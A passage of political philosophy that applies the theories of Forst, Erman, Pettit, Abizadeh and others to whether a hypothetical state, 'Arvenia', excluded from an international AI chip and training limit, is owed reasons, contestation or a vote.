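Forst objects to both Erman and Neyer, and his objection would probably extend to Buchanan and Keohane. In the 2014 volume, he replies that the right to justification requires institutions through which the people subject to rules can co-author them, as well as rules that others could justify to everyone as equals. In his view, justice therefore demands democracy in politics, and democracy is not merely a useful way of reaching just results.

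Forst reads Erman as saying that people can make democratic claims only where a working democratic community already exists. On this reading, if a community ruled or exploited people outside its borders, they could respond only in what Forst calls a "reduced" way, by asking for reasons. He also worries about people whom a democracy wrongly excludes. If political rights depend on people exercising them together, as Erman argues, then Forst says groups without the vote could never have claimed it, since they had no part in that joint exercise. He would first ask "Who dominates whom?" and draw the boundaries of a political community from the answer, even if they span several countries.

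This is not quite fair to Erman. Her principle covers everyone an authority actually rules, whether or not it recognises them as members, and she presents this as an advantage over Habermas, who starts from an existing legal community. Women without the vote lived their whole lives under the same laws as men and shared most of their fortunes, so they would easily have qualified. Forst himself calls her wording ambivalent.

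But Erman's condition of interdependence seems open to objection, because dependence can be mostly one-sided. An empire may control a colony's courts, trade and schools, so that the colony's people depend on the empire for nearly everything while it depends on them for very little. If equal influence requires each side's interests to depend on the other's, the colony might not qualify because it is so weak. Erman surely would not want that result. She could let one-sided dependence count, but her principle would then be closer to Forst's view.

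In his 2011 paper, Forst argues against Neyer that experts or representatives can't justify a norm on behalf of the people subject to it. Even if a court struck down the Danish beer tax for the right reasons, the German brewers would have had no part in making the law it applied. Forst also argues that whether the EU is just depends on how it treats groups beyond its own citizens, such as migrants, neighbouring states and the distant regions that its farm and environmental policies affect. He calls such groups "demoi of subjection", peoples who belong together politically because the same outside power governs them.

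He fears that the EU may instead come to base its legitimacy on rising living standards while experts make the decisions. The same fear applies to comparative benefit. An AI treaty that prevented disasters, respected human rights and published its data could meet much of Buchanan and Keohane's standard, but Forst would still find it unjust if Arvenians had no part in making its rules. He also would not accept calling it unjust but legitimate, because he holds that basic justice determines what counts as legitimate.

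In practice, Forst's position may be closer to Buchanan and Keohane's than this sounds. Buchanan and Keohane are asking which institutions deserve support for now, and one can support a flawed AI agency while demanding seats on its board. Forst leaves room for this because he is willing to call effective contestation democratic, even though the gains from it may remain "a step removed" from full control over those who rule. He thinks the gap between such gains and making a country more democratic may be large, but is a difference of degree.

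The concession depends on the word "effective". If Arvenia's lawyers speak for a week and the limit stays at 10,000 because nobody had to listen, Forst has no reason to call this a democratic gain.

### What a vote adds to good reasons

A vote matters most when there are good reasons on each side. Erman develops this point in a later essay, *On the Relationship between Global Justice and Global Democracy*, which treats equal respect for persons as a principle that underlies democracy and that democratic procedures must follow. Within that limit, people can reasonably disagree. One citizen may want a generous welfare state and another lower taxes and more individual freedom, though both accept that people are equals. Since they can't discuss it for ever, Erman thinks a democratic decision is the most defensible way to settle the matter, even though some will think the outcome unjust. A scheme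 that treats one race as inferior can be ruled out by argument before anyone votes, but argument often isn't enough to decide between two decent schemes.

The dispute over the chip limit could easily be of this kind. Suppose everyone, including Arvenia, accepts that there must be some limit, and competent engineers defend figures from 8,000 to 20,000 chips. A lower limit leaves more room for error, but a higher one spares more hospitals and weather services. The four states choose 10,000 and give sound reasons, though they could have given equally sound reasons for 16,000, which would have saved Arvenia's data centre. The next year they choose a low figure for memory chips, again with sound reasons.

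Arvenia could lose like this every time, even if every argument it received were good, because the four always choose among the good arguments. A vote would give it a small share in that choice and let it trade its support on memory chips for a better deal on data centres. This seems to be the clearest way in which a vote is worth more than even a very good reason.

In other cases, a vote protects a state less than a right to justification does. Sixty of 101 states might vote for the limit because they compete with Arvenia's farmers and want those farmers' harvests to fail. Arvenia would have had its vote and lost. A qualified veto would protect it, because its objection passes the tests of reciprocity and generality and the majority's reason does not. Replying to the philosopher Anthony Simon Laden, another critic in the 2014 volume, Forst says that people have a right to take part in actual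 discussions and also a right not to be overpowered by discussions that lack justification, and he does not want to trade one for the other.

Whether the right to justification is weaker than a vote depends on which version Arvenia gets. It is clearly weaker if the four states both publish their reasons and judge them. Erman's channel is weaker in one respect, because it lets the four choose among good reasons, but with an independent judge it could do more for Arvenia's data centre than one vote in 101. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, a small undemocratic country can insist on little for itself, though democracies can collectively insist on a good deal.

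Forst's full version of the right to justification is at least as strong as a vote, because it combines an equal part in making the rules with a veto over badly justified ones. It can't replace a vote because it already includes one, or something that gives people as much control. If the four states offer Arvenia a right to justification instead of a vote, they are offering one of the weaker versions, even if they quote Forst.

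### Is an excluded state more like Denmark?

The Barsebäck case is a good comparison for a country worried about what American or Chinese companies do at home. A dangerous AI model trained in California could harm people in Arvenia, just as an accident at the Swedish plant could have harmed Danes. Arvenians can then ask for reasons and, on Erman's view, for a proper channel to ask through, but they can't claim equal influence over American policy.

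Forst might largely agree about this case. In reply to the political theorist Simon Caney, he distinguishes people affected by a decision from people subject to it. He says everyone has a general moral right to justification when other people's actions affect them in morally relevant ways, but claims of political and social justice, including the claim to co-author the rules, arise in relations of rule or domination. Living near another country's reactor is not obviously such a relation, although it could become one if Sweden could endanger the Danes as it pleased and they could not hold it to account.

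A state forbidden to train frontier AI is in a different position. Suppose Sweden keeps Barsebäck running but forbids Denmark to build any reactor, and gets every uranium supplier to refuse Danish orders. Sweden says, truthfully, that an accident in Denmark could poison Swedes. The Danes now face more than a risk from next door, because Sweden is deciding their policy on nuclear power while continuing to use it.

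How closely an excluded state resembles these Danes depends on the rule. Defenders of chip controls can say that a seller may refuse a customer without becoming his ruler. That is true of a baker in a town with ten bakeries, but it is less convincing when the world has only a few sellers and their governments act together. It also doesn't describe the November 2026 rule, which requires an American licence when one Malaysian firm sells to another.

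A training cap with inspectors would go further. It would forbid certain work inside the excluded state, inspectors would check for violations, and the limit would be adjusted as technology changed. The state would then be subject to an authority systematically and over time, as Erman's principle requires, though only in one field.

Arvenia would still have trouble meeting Erman's condition of interdependent interests. Its schools, roads and pensions have little to do with the four chip-making states, so on Erman's view its position remains closer to Denmark's, and it can claim reasons but not equal influence. The usual argument for a worldwide cap makes this conclusion harder to accept. The cap's supporters believe that a reckless developer anywhere could kill everyone. If they are right, each country's survival depends on restraint in all the others, and people need to survive to have any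 of their other interests met. If the rule-makers cite this shared danger as the reason Arvenia must obey, they can't easily ignore it when Arvenia asks to take part.

They could answer that nuclear war also threatens everyone without making humanity a single electorate. That seems right, because one common danger does not create the kind of shared life in which people vote together on taxes and schools. But a common danger does seem to be a good reason to share control of whatever body manages it.

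Forst's theory supports this more directly, because he allows for many overlapping political communities, each matched to a particular relation of power. Arvenians would need a part in setting the limit that binds them, but not a vote in American elections. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, this could mean seats on the Executive Council for states other than the United States and China, or an assembly of members that must approve any lower limit.

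Co-authorship of one country's export controls is harder to imagine, since Congress will not give Malaysia seats. The two governments could perhaps set up a joint panel to review the controls, and the United States could agree in advance to follow its rulings. Malaysia would then have effective contestation, which is more than Erman clearly promises the Danes but less than Forst thinks people can claim from those who rule them.

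## Contestatory democracy: the power to challenge rules made by others

Forst would count Malaysia's joint panel as only a partial gain. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit values the power to challenge more highly. In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002), he divides democracy into an electoral and a contestatory dimension and considers contestation at least as important as elections. If he is right, an excluded state that gets a proper hearing but no vote may still have a good deal of democratic power.

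### Authors and editors

On Pettit's account, a people acts together in elections as the author of its laws. It chooses between politicians who compete to propose policies, and it can remove them if they break their promises. In contestation, individuals or groups act separately, in a role closer to an editor's. They challenge a law that somebody else has written, and an impartial body can amend or reject it if the challenge is good.

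A newspaper editor can control an article without writing any of it. She can cut a bad paragraph, which Pettit calls interventional control. If reporters know she checks figures, they will take more care with them (inhibitory control). If she prints an article unchanged, she shares responsibility for it because she could have stopped it (virtual control). Citizens who have somewhere to take their complaints control their government in the same three ways, so a court that hears few cases may still have a large effect.

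Authors and editors guard against different mistakes. Pettit wants government to follow public reasons, which are considerations that everyone in a community accepts as relevant, and knows the others accept, even if people weigh them differently. A government can overlook a policy that these reasons support, such as a cheap vaccine programme that no minister has thought of. Elections help prevent this because rival parties look for neglected ideas. A government can also adopt a policy that public reasons don't support, such as a road that raises the value of a minister's land. Elections are worse at catching this mistake because insiders can hide what they do and a majority can vote for its own interests.

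Pettit's example is Tasmania, which until the mid-1990s kept laws that discriminated against homosexuals, apparently with majority support. Gay Tasmanians could vote but were too few to change the laws. A UN convention against such discrimination helped them, because the Australian federal government had signed it and so had the legal power to overrule Tasmania.

The power to challenge rules made by others can be called democratic if democracy means more than elections. Pettit (2025), in *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, points out that people have used the word in a purely electoral sense only since the middle of the nineteenth century. The Greek *demokratia* was a system in which citizens had a good deal of equal power. Pettit defines democracy by the goal of empowering ordinary people, and elections are one way to do that.

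### Freedom under a kind master

Pettit's case for contestation rests on an old republican idea of freedom. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but he is still a slave, because the master could change his mind. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) calls the freedom he lacks non-domination. A person has it in a given choice to the extent that nobody else can interfere without that person's permission or control. For Pettit, domination is therefore exposure to power that one does not control, even if its holder never uses it.

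On this definition, the United States would dominate Malaysia even if Malaysian companies got every chip licence they applied for, as long as officials in Washington could refuse them next year for any reason they liked. Such a reversal is plausible, given how soon the American government abandoned its AI Diffusion Rule.

The argument for contestation starts from non-domination. People need laws to protect them from one another, but a state strong enough to enforce those laws can dominate them itself. A benevolent colonial governor might settle every quarrel fairly, yet nothing would force him to go on doing so. People therefore need control over the state as well as benefits from it. They cannot each have a veto over every law, because they disagree. Majority control isn't enough either, because the majority would dominate a permanent ethnic or religious minority. Pettit concludes that everyone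 must share in imposing the terms on which the government acts. Long public argument tends to produce standards that all sides appeal to, such as free speech or the rule of law. Citizens must be able to make officials drop policies that violate these standards, and contestation lets even a single citizen do so.

In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit compares this view with theories that base a state's legitimacy on the benefits it provides or on its merits. He concludes that only popular control ensures that the state does not dominate people.

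He also has a test for whether people have enough control. Suppose a family learns that the government will build a prison near their house. If officials chose the site through a procedure that follows shared standards, the family can put the choice down to tough luck. But if the family has reason to think a hostile or indifferent official was behind it, the state is probably dominating them. Arvenia could likewise ask whether the engineers' figures for the 10,000-chip limit just happened to fall below the size of its data centre, or whether the four chip-making states put the limit there to stop it.

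Non-domination does not entitle a country to do whatever it wants. An individual's basic liberties are choices that everyone can have at the same time, which rules out harming others. Pettit thinks a people's "sovereign liberties" have comparable limits and don't include unilaterally adding to climate change or antibiotic resistance. Similarly, limiting AI training that endangers other countries would not necessarily be domination. But every people must have the same liberties, so the four would need to explain why their own large data centres are acceptable and Arvenia's is not.

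### What a challenge needs

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit names three preconditions of contestation: a basis for challenging a decision, a channel for raising the challenge, and a forum that hears and answers it.

The basis is a set of reasons that both sides accept as relevant. Without it, Arvenia could only threaten the four states or beg them. Suppose the four admit that they chose 10,000 because it was the figure they could all live with. Arvenia can prove that crop forecasting has nothing to do with viruses, but its proof doesn't contradict anything they have said. Arvenia also has no basis for a challenge if their reason is that they want to stay ahead, because it doesn't accept this as a reason.

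A fair vote can also leave a decision without a basis. Pettit shows this with a problem in the mathematics of voting that also arises in a simple AI case. Three states must decide whether to stop a data centre. They agree to stop it if it could train a model able to design viruses, or if thieves could easily steal such a model from it, and otherwise to leave it alone.

| | Could it train such a model? | Could thieves easily steal one? | Stop it? |
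|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Yes | No | Yes |
| State B | No | Yes | Yes |
| State C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each state is consistent, but a majority rejects each of the two reasons for stopping the centre, and a majority still votes to stop it. If the owner asks why, the group cannot give a reason that it accepts as a whole. Pettit and the political theorist Christian List proved that no voting procedure that treats all voters and all questions even-handedly can guarantee consistent results for every possible pattern of opinion.

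A small council can notice that its decisions contradict each other and reconsider them, but millions of people voting in a referendum cannot, so Pettit wants the people to rule mainly through representatives. By the same argument, a worldwide referendum on AI limits would give everyone a say but might produce a result that nobody could defend.

In his 2002 paper, Pettit adds transparency to the preconditions because a decision is hard to challenge if its makers keep its basis to themselves, even when that basis is good. If the four publish the limit without their calculations, Arvenia has to guess which argument to attack.

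A good argument against a rule is of little use without a channel for submitting it. An Arvenian farmers' union might find an arithmetical mistake in the published calculations, but it cannot file a complaint if the panel accepts complaints only from the four states that wrote the rule. A channel can also be too expensive to use, for example if a case requires a year of work from specialist lawyers and Arvenia's foreign ministry employs only two.

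If there is a channel but no proper forum, Arvenia's complaint might go back to the office that chose the limit. Even if that office is honest, Arvenia can't know that, and Pettit thinks contestation depends on both sides being confident that good challenges will succeed and bad ones fail. He cites evidence from the psychologist Tom Tyler and others that people tend to accept a ruling if they regard the process as impartial, even if they dislike the result. The forum must also be able to get the decision changed.

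Public protest can sometimes substitute for a forum. Pettit mentions Victorian Britain, where newspapers repeatedly exposed abuses in factories and on emigrant ships, and a worried government responded, leading to better conditions. But those officials had to contend with British public opinion, while the four states have much less to fear from angry newspapers in Arvenia.

### Why states and not a world electorate

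Pettit is optimistic about international bodies that nobody elects. He looks for a substitute for each purpose that elections serve. Domestic elections push politicians to look for useful policies, but national governments already have good reason to look for useful agreements with each other. Elections also stop a clique from holding on to power, and fixed terms for officials can do this too. Finally, elections keep officials accountable, and he thinks contestation can do this internationally, perhaps even better than it does domestically. There are far fewer governments than citizens, and each has more power to insist that an international body publish its reasons and accept an impartial hearing.

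Like Buchanan and Keohane, Pettit doubts that anyone could hold elections for most of these bodies. In his 2016 paper, he expects the world to remain divided into states, since a state that dissolved itself would leave its territory for another to take. So he looks to an association of states to give citizens control. If citizens control their own government and no outsider dominates it, they also have some control over the bodies it joins. He still finds the idea of an elected second chamber of the UN interesting, but suggests using it to challenge the General Assembly and the Security Council, much as the European Parliament can reject proposals from the European Commission.

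This arrangement works only for people whose government represents them. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit starts from peoples who already have representative states that do not dominate them. He argues that these states should arrange the world so that none of them is at the mercy of another state, a company or an international agency. They should also do what they can to help peoples without such a state get one. Elections alone do not make a state representative in this sense, because an elected government might still treat a permanent minority as it pleases. A state that cannot protect or feed its people also falls short, even if its leaders mean well.

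The general who rules Arvenia clearly fails. Pettit would still talk to him, because nearly all governments claim to speak for their people and others can hold them to that claim. But Arvenia's position is weaker than that of a state with an elected government. Pettit thinks it matters when one state dominates another only because citizens lose control over their own government, and Arvenians have no such control to lose. The farmers could still object to the four as a second master, much as they can on Forst's theory, but the claim would be theirs, not the state's.

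A representative state can also be too weak to stand up to a strong one. By Pettit's standard, a people is free if its representatives can speak frankly in negotiations without having to plead. He warns that powerful states may have undue influence over international bodies, so weaker states may need to join together and resist them directly. For instance, he suggests that mineral-rich countries could agree not to undercut each other's environmental rules to attract mining companies. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia might similarly refuse to host new American-owned data centres until they had a hearing on the chip rule. If Malaysia tried this alone, it would probably lose the investment to Thailand.

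### The power to begin

The American philosopher James Bohman's objection to contestation is roughly that people can contest only what others have already proposed. In *Democracy Across Borders* (2007), he asks for a democratic minimum, the least power that people need to be free from domination and to make their institutions more democratic. This minimum includes the power to start deliberation about a common concern, as well as the power to respond when others have started it.

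Suppose Arvenia gets its panel, wins, and opens its 15,000-chip centre. It now wants the four states to guarantee that their hospitals' best diagnostic models will also be available to Arvenian doctors. The four have never discussed this, so there is no decision to challenge. Whoever controls the agenda can keep such a matter off it for years without giving anyone grounds for complaint. Under Bohman's minimum, Arvenia could put the question on the agenda and the four would have to consider it, though they could still refuse.

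Pettit leaves some room for this. He expects the line between editing and authoring to blur, as it does when an editor suggests so many changes that she becomes a co-author, and he thinks forums for complaints may become sources of new proposals. But Arvenia could not insist on either. Bohman's addition seems worth having, and it would place little burden on the rule-makers, who would have to discuss a proposal but not adopt it.

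### Can outsiders edit what they did not write?

Forst thinks the division between editing and authoring is a mistake. If the four states write the treaty's purposes, set up the panel and decide what counts as evidence, Arvenia can correct their work only by their own standards. It might win every case and still live under a system it would never have designed. The co-authorship Forst demands would therefore have to cover the rules for hearing complaints too.

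This reflects a disagreement between Pettit and Forst about what is wrong with domination. Pettit worries mainly about people's choices, which are insecure as long as somebody else could take them away, while Forst worries about people's standing, which suffers when others rule them without owing them a justification. A reliable panel could make Arvenia's choices secure but still treat Arvenia as a petitioner. Forst would object to that, though Pettit might see little left to complain about.

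The republican reply is that Pettit never meant editing to stand alone. Within a country, he wants elections too. Between countries, the governments that set up an international body and write its brief act as authors, and the people it affects can hold it to that brief. This reply works well for a country that helped negotiate a treaty, but an excluded state had no vote in making the rule and so lacks the authorship Pettit relies on. Forst therefore seems to have the stronger argument about AI rules. Even so, Arvenia would be foolish to turn down a strong panel just because it had not helped design it.

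Some international lawyers object instead that Pettit underrates how much international institutions themselves dominate states. Poor countries in a trade body, for example, may have to follow rules that richer members wrote. Pettit himself says that leaving such a body can become so damaging that no government would seriously consider it, and that joining can look like signing a slave contract. His optimism about contestation is also limited, because he expects its preconditions to hold only in institutions that no country or group of countries dominates. The Security Council, with its five permanent vetoes, hardly fits that description, and neither would the US–Chinese Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose.

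By 2016, Pettit had written more about this danger, naming the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization among the bodies that could dominate a people. He says international agencies must find standards that all their members can recognize and keep to policies consistent with those standards, or they may dominate their own members. In his view, states should act jointly when they help a people in need, so that nobody comes to depend on a single benefactor, and they should intervene in another country only on the basis of standards that are already widely accepted.

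So the lawyers' criticism damages Pettit's early optimism more than his theory, which explains quite well why a two-member council would dominate everyone else. But he doesn't explain who could make such a council obey shared standards. He relies on many centres of power checking one another, including courts, governments and campaign groups. A familiar complaint is that spreading power so widely lets too many people block a decision. Pettit rejects this as a criticism of divided government at home in *Dispersing Power within the State*. People who fear an AI disaster within a few years will want to know whether the complaint is also wrong about a training cap. Contestation is at least less obstructive than a veto, because a challenger has to win the argument before anything changes.

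### A procedure for an AI rule

Pettit does not write rules of procedure, but his theory is definite enough to suggest some for the 10,000-chip limit.

Any state that the limit constrains should be able to challenge it, whether or not that state has signed anything. People and organisations inside the state should also be able to file challenges without their government's permission. Otherwise a military ruler could silence a farmers' union. Pettit notes in *International Representation by State-independent Bodies* that trade unions, cities and religious groups already play a part in some international organisations. To keep the number of challenges manageable, the panel could require challengers to show that the limit stops them from doing something specific.

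They would then have to argue that public reasons don't support the limit. They might show that the limit protects the four states' companies rather than anyone's safety, that the evidence supports a higher one, or that inspections would remove the danger and be less of a burden. They could also object that the four states exempt themselves even though the same reasons for the restriction apply to them. It would not be enough to say that Arvenia dislikes the limit or that the general wants a bigger data centre to outdo his neighbour.

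The panel must be independent of the rule-makers. The four could choose three members and the constrained states another three, and those six could choose a chair. Members would serve a single fixed term and have their own engineers, so they could check the four's calculations themselves. Pettit's domestic model is the electoral commission, which draws constituency boundaries because politicians can't be trusted to draw their own.

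He sets no deadlines, but a slow answer could be as bad for Arvenia as a refusal, because a half-built data centre costs money every month. The four might have to publish their reasons and hear objections before the limit takes effect, then answer any later challenge within 30 days, and the panel might have to rule within another 90. If the danger is urgent, the limit could apply from the first day and lapse for the challenger if the four miss their deadline. It should not lapse because the panel is slow, since every challenger would then have a motive to drag out the case.

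If Arvenia wins, the panel should be able to order an exemption or a higher limit, not just recommend one. To meet Bohman's objection, a group of perhaps ten constrained states could also put a new proposal to the four and require a reasoned reply within six months.

The remedy is the hardest part to secure. A panel can rule that Arvenia may have 15,000 chips, but the four could still refuse to sell them. The four would need to bind themselves in advance, for example by passing laws that oblige their export offices to issue a licence whenever the panel orders one. Their legislatures could later repeal those laws. Arvenia's best protection against that is probably an agreement with the other constrained states that they will all refuse entry to the inspectors on whom the limit depends if the four ignore a ruling.

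## Critics who find reasons too little, and critics who deny they are owed

Some critics would say that Arvenia was getting too little even if the four chip-making states obeyed every ruling of such a panel. Some of them think Arvenia should help set the limit or be free to refuse it, and some suspect that a hearing would mainly make the four states look fair. Other critics deny that Arvenia has any claim to a hearing, because they think people owe justice only to those who live under the same institutions.

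### Coercion at the border

One of the best arguments that reasons are not enough comes from a dispute about immigration. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh, 2008) addresses people who believe that a state must answer democratically to those it coerces. Many of them also believe that a democratic country may decide by itself whom to let in. Abizadeh thinks they can't consistently hold both beliefs, because states use force on foreigners at the border.

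The argument starts from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of personal autonomy. To run their own lives, people need the mental ability to make plans, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence, meaning that nobody subjects them to his will by coercion or manipulation. Coercion always damages people's independence, even when it leaves their abilities intact and their options adequate. Pettit's slave with a kind master may have plenty of good options, but he still lives only as his master permits.

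Coercion therefore needs a justification, and on Abizadeh's account liberals and democrats ask for different kinds. Liberals ask whether the rule could be justified to everyone it coerces, as free and equal people, which a philosopher could work out without consulting them. Democrats ask whether those people had a real opportunity to take part in making the rule, on terms that respect their freedom and equality. An enlightened autocrat's laws could fully pass the liberal test and still lack democratic legitimacy. If a border coerces foreigners, they too must be able to take part in deciding how the country runs it.

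Abizadeh does not conclude that all borders must be open, because foreigners and citizens might decide together that each country should control its own. Abizadeh also does not require every foreigner to vote, and leaves open whether representatives could take part for them. But the standard would not be met if a permanent majority used its votes to impose its will without giving reasons.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the four could satisfy Arvenia by publishing a better explanation. It is less serious for Forst, who also rejects imagined assent as a substitute for real procedures. Abizadeh could even agree with Erman that the Danes near Barsebäck are entitled to reasons but not to equal influence, because the Swedish reactor endangers them without coercing them.

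In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, David Miller (2010) replies that Abizadeh overlooks the difference between coercion and prevention. Roughly, coercion makes someone do a particular thing, while prevention stops them from doing one. A robber with a gun coerces his victim into handing over a wallet. A farmer who locks a gate prevents walkers from crossing one field, but they can still walk elsewhere. Prevention limits people's freedom without necessarily undermining their autonomy. Someone Canada turns away, for example, can still build a life at home or try Australia. Miller concludes that border controls give foreigners no claim to a democratic say.

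*Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (Abizadeh 2010) responds to Miller, but the first article already contains an answer. It counts both physically keeping someone out of a territory and threatening to punish people who enter as coercive. The number of good options left affects only whether a person's options are adequate. Coercion reduces their independence however many good options remain, because someone else's will has decided the matter. A road closed by an armed guard therefore affects our autonomy differently from one closed by a landslide.

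Abizadeh seems right that people can be subject to force even when they have other places to go, but the principle may cover too many people. Arvenia's law against burglary threatens anyone on earth who might come to Arvenia to steal, and few of us would give them all a say in it. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* proposes that state coercion needs democratic legitimation only for people subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. This would exclude the would-be burglar, who can stay at home. Arvenia can't leave the world chip market, so a permanent limit would probably meet this condition, though a two-year pause might not.

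Chip rules are also more complicated than borders because the force often falls on someone other than the foreign buyer. When the United States forbids an American company to export, it threatens the company, and the buyer never gets the goods. Under the November 2026 rule, a Malaysian firm that sells to its neighbour without a licence also risks American penalties. Miller's distinction doesn't help to defend the sanctions that Scher and colleagues would use to back their training cap, because those sanctions are meant to make a country do one particular thing, which is to sign.

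A plain refusal to supply chips could still be easier to defend if it closes one option and not many. The 10,000-chip limit affects many plans, even though Arvenia could still fill two-thirds of its building and make rougher forecasts, because the same centre could also serve farmers, hospitals, universities and the coastguard. A country that can't get advanced chips, run large training runs or use other countries' best models has lost something that a great many plans depend on, so it is more like someone without electricity than someone whom Canada has turned away.

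A ban on one dangerous use, such as designing viruses, would remove only one option, and hardly anyone's autonomy would suffer. Good access to foreign models would restore many of the lost options, although Arvenia would then depend on whoever supplied them. Miller's distinction therefore gives rule-makers a reason to write narrow rules but does little to justify broad ones.

### Only the rules they accept

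A diplomat from an excluded state would probably invoke sovereignty before autonomy. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled on American support for armed rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had complained that Nicaragua was building up excessive forces. In paragraph 269 of the judgment, which Kulaga quotes, the Court answered that no rules limit a state's armaments except "such rules as may be accepted by the State concerned, by treaty or otherwise", and that this applies to every state without exception.

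If a country may have as many tanks as it likes until it agrees to a limit, it can hardly have less freedom over a computer centre for its farmers. Consent also protects a weak state in a way that reasons can't, because the state can refuse without having to prove its case to anyone.

However, Kulaga points out that the passage's phrase "may be accepted" could refer to a state's express consent or merely to a rule's general acceptability. The Court has also never explained exactly what part consent plays in making customary law. There are also reasons to doubt that consent gives law its authority, since a state that fails to object has not necessarily agreed, and a state can freely agree to something wicked.

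A bigger problem for Arvenia is that the sellers can appeal to consent too. The four never promised it any chips, so they have no duty to deliver them. In the Nicaragua judgment itself, the Court held that the American trade embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervention, although it did breach a treaty between the two countries. An excluded state that relies on consent therefore has a strong legal objection to a training cap it never signed, but very little basis for opposing an export ban unless it can also claim to be owed reasons.

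Requiring Arvenia's consent also fails to account for its neighbours. Suppose the four are right about the danger, and Arvenia wants to train a model that could help terrorists design a virus. If Arvenia may refuse every limit without giving a reason, it is treating its neighbours as it accuses the four of treating Arvenia, which Forst's test of reciprocity rules out.

Christiano tries to keep the appeal of consent by adding fair conditions. In his fair democratic association, as Lefkowitz describes it, democratic states make much of international law by free and fair agreement. Like Pettit, Christiano prefers an association of states to a world electorate. A country that would lose every vote in a world parliament can decline to negotiate, and a country with a lot at stake can put more effort into the talks. The result isn't meant to be impartial, since each side bargains for its own advantage,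 but no country has to accept a bad deal.

Lefkowitz thinks the first question is whether states may do without a common rule at all. Two countries that can't agree on a common market may go without one, and neither wrongs the other. But they can't treat each other justly without rules about invasion or cross-border pollution, so they have a duty to submit to such rules. A chip limit could be of either kind. If the four want the limit in order to keep their companies ahead, Arvenia may stay out. If one reckless training run could kill people everywhere, the limit would be more like a pollution rule, which states have a duty to submit to.

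In that case, though, Arvenia has a better claim to a vote. Christiano's case against world democracy relies partly on countries having unequal stakes. Lefkowitz measures stakes by people's interest in the activity that a rule regulates, not by how much a particular rule would affect them. By this measure, climate policy looks like one of very few matters in which everyone on earth has a large and roughly equal stake. AI that could cause human extinction would surely be another. So if AI is dangerous enough that Arvenia has no right to refuse a limit on it, a main objection to letting Arvenia vote on such a limit no longer applies.

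Lefkowitz also argues, less helpfully for Arvenia, that international law can bind states that neither voted for it nor fairly agreed to it. On Raz's theory of authority, people should defer to an authority if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by following their own judgment, provided that getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for themselves. Politicians usually know little about foreigners' interests and have strong incentives to favour their own citizens, so international rules can improve on their judgment without being very good. Even a flawed treaty body may judge better than the general who rules Arvenia whether his data centre endangers Brazilians. If so, he would owe it to the Brazilians, not to the treaty body, to obey its rules.

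Christiano denies that good results can give an institution this kind of authority. They may give Arvenia a reason to comply with a ruling, but not a duty to comply when it thinks the ruling is wrong. Lefkowitz replies that Christiano would deny authority to good institutions because they are imperfect. This reply seems fair, since Arvenia's own judgment may be biased too.

But the four chip-making states could not easily use this argument. Lefkowitz wants evidence that an institution is making a good-faith effort to work out what justice requires, and he thinks meeting the standard that Buchanan and Keohane propose provides it. An institution that systematically discriminates in applying its rules can't plausibly claim good faith. The four states exempt their own data centres, so unless they can explain the exemption, Arvenia has no reason to trust their judgment over its own.

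### When reasons serve the strong

The American philosopher Amy Allen is more concerned about the reasons themselves than about the lack of a vote. In a chapter of Forst's 2014 volume, she observes that people without power can demand justifications from their rulers, but rulers can also use justifications to make their rule look natural. Critics have long argued that European ideas of reason treated women, black people and colonised peoples as too emotional or too close to nature to be fully rational. Such ideas helped to justify making these people obey and ignoring their objections.

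Allen argues that we can't simply step outside these arrangements to judge them, because we learned to reason inside them. Children have to accept "because I said so" long before they can tell whether their parents have good reasons. Allen thinks we should be less confident that reason lets us tell legitimate power from illegitimate power, though she doesn't want to give up on reason.

A forum on AI could easily go wrong in this way. The four might define a "responsible" state as one that accepts the limit, then treat Arvenia's objection as proof that it isn't responsible enough to have the chips. Laden describes a teacher who similarly takes her students' resistance to her decisions as a sign of their immaturity.

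Forst replies that his theory already covers such cases. He thinks power generally works through what people take to be reasons. A person who is led to do something she would not otherwise have done must have seen some reason to do it, whether a sound argument, a threat or a lie. Patriarchy has power over people because they accept the stories that justify it. But critics need reason to expose those stories, and Forst does not see what else Allen could use.

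Forst also rejects Allen's suggestion that his idea of respect may belong to modern European culture. He argues that this would imply that people fighting oppression elsewhere were appealing to foreign moral ideas, and that it confuses where an idea comes from with whether it is valid. Forst is convincing on this point, but Allen's practical worry remains. An unfair assumption can seem reasonable to everyone at a hearing, including Arvenia's own delegates if they trained at the same universities as the other side.

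The political scientist Kevin Olson is more concerned with who is good at giving reasons. Academics, consultants and politicians do it for a living, so they may mistake it for an essential part of being human. Drawing on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, Olson points out that people constantly sort one another into groups by accent, vocabulary and self-confidence. When a man speaks clumsily at a meeting, others may judge what sort of person he is as well as his argument, and he may conclude that speaking is best left to experts. A politics based on giving reasons could therefore favour the people who already do most of the talking.

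States have a similar problem. Kulaga discusses the complaint that courts and scholars tend to ignore weaker states when they work out what customary law requires. The problem is worse when decision-makers can't read a country's language or when money is short. It is probably worse still for AI, because a country that has never trained a frontier model may employ nobody who can check a claim about one.

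Forst answers that he never meant to limit justification to elaborate argument. People who hold up pictures of missing relatives in a public square are also demanding reasons, and he suspects some class bias in Olson's assumption that most people are less good at it. His reply is fair for protest but less reassuring for a technical hearing, where a farmer who brings in a diseased maize plant will probably lose to an engineer who presents slides. The four could reduce this disadvantage by paying for engineers whom Arvenia chooses, hearing farmers in their own language, and publishing the calculations in a form others can rerun.

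Bajaj and Rossi (2018), in *Noumenal Power, Reasons, and Justification*, attack Forst's link between power and justification. Even if power works by giving people reasons, it does not always require a justification. Someone who obeys because he fears the ruler's secret police has recognised a reason to obey, though nobody has justified anything to him. Arvenia might likewise sign a chip treaty out of fear, without being given a justification.

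Forst can grant most of this. In his 2014 reply to Allen, he uses "justification" so broadly that a believable threat counts as one. In that sense, the four give Arvenia a justification just by threatening it. A right to *good* reasons therefore needs a separate argument, and Forst has one, based on treating people as ends in themselves.

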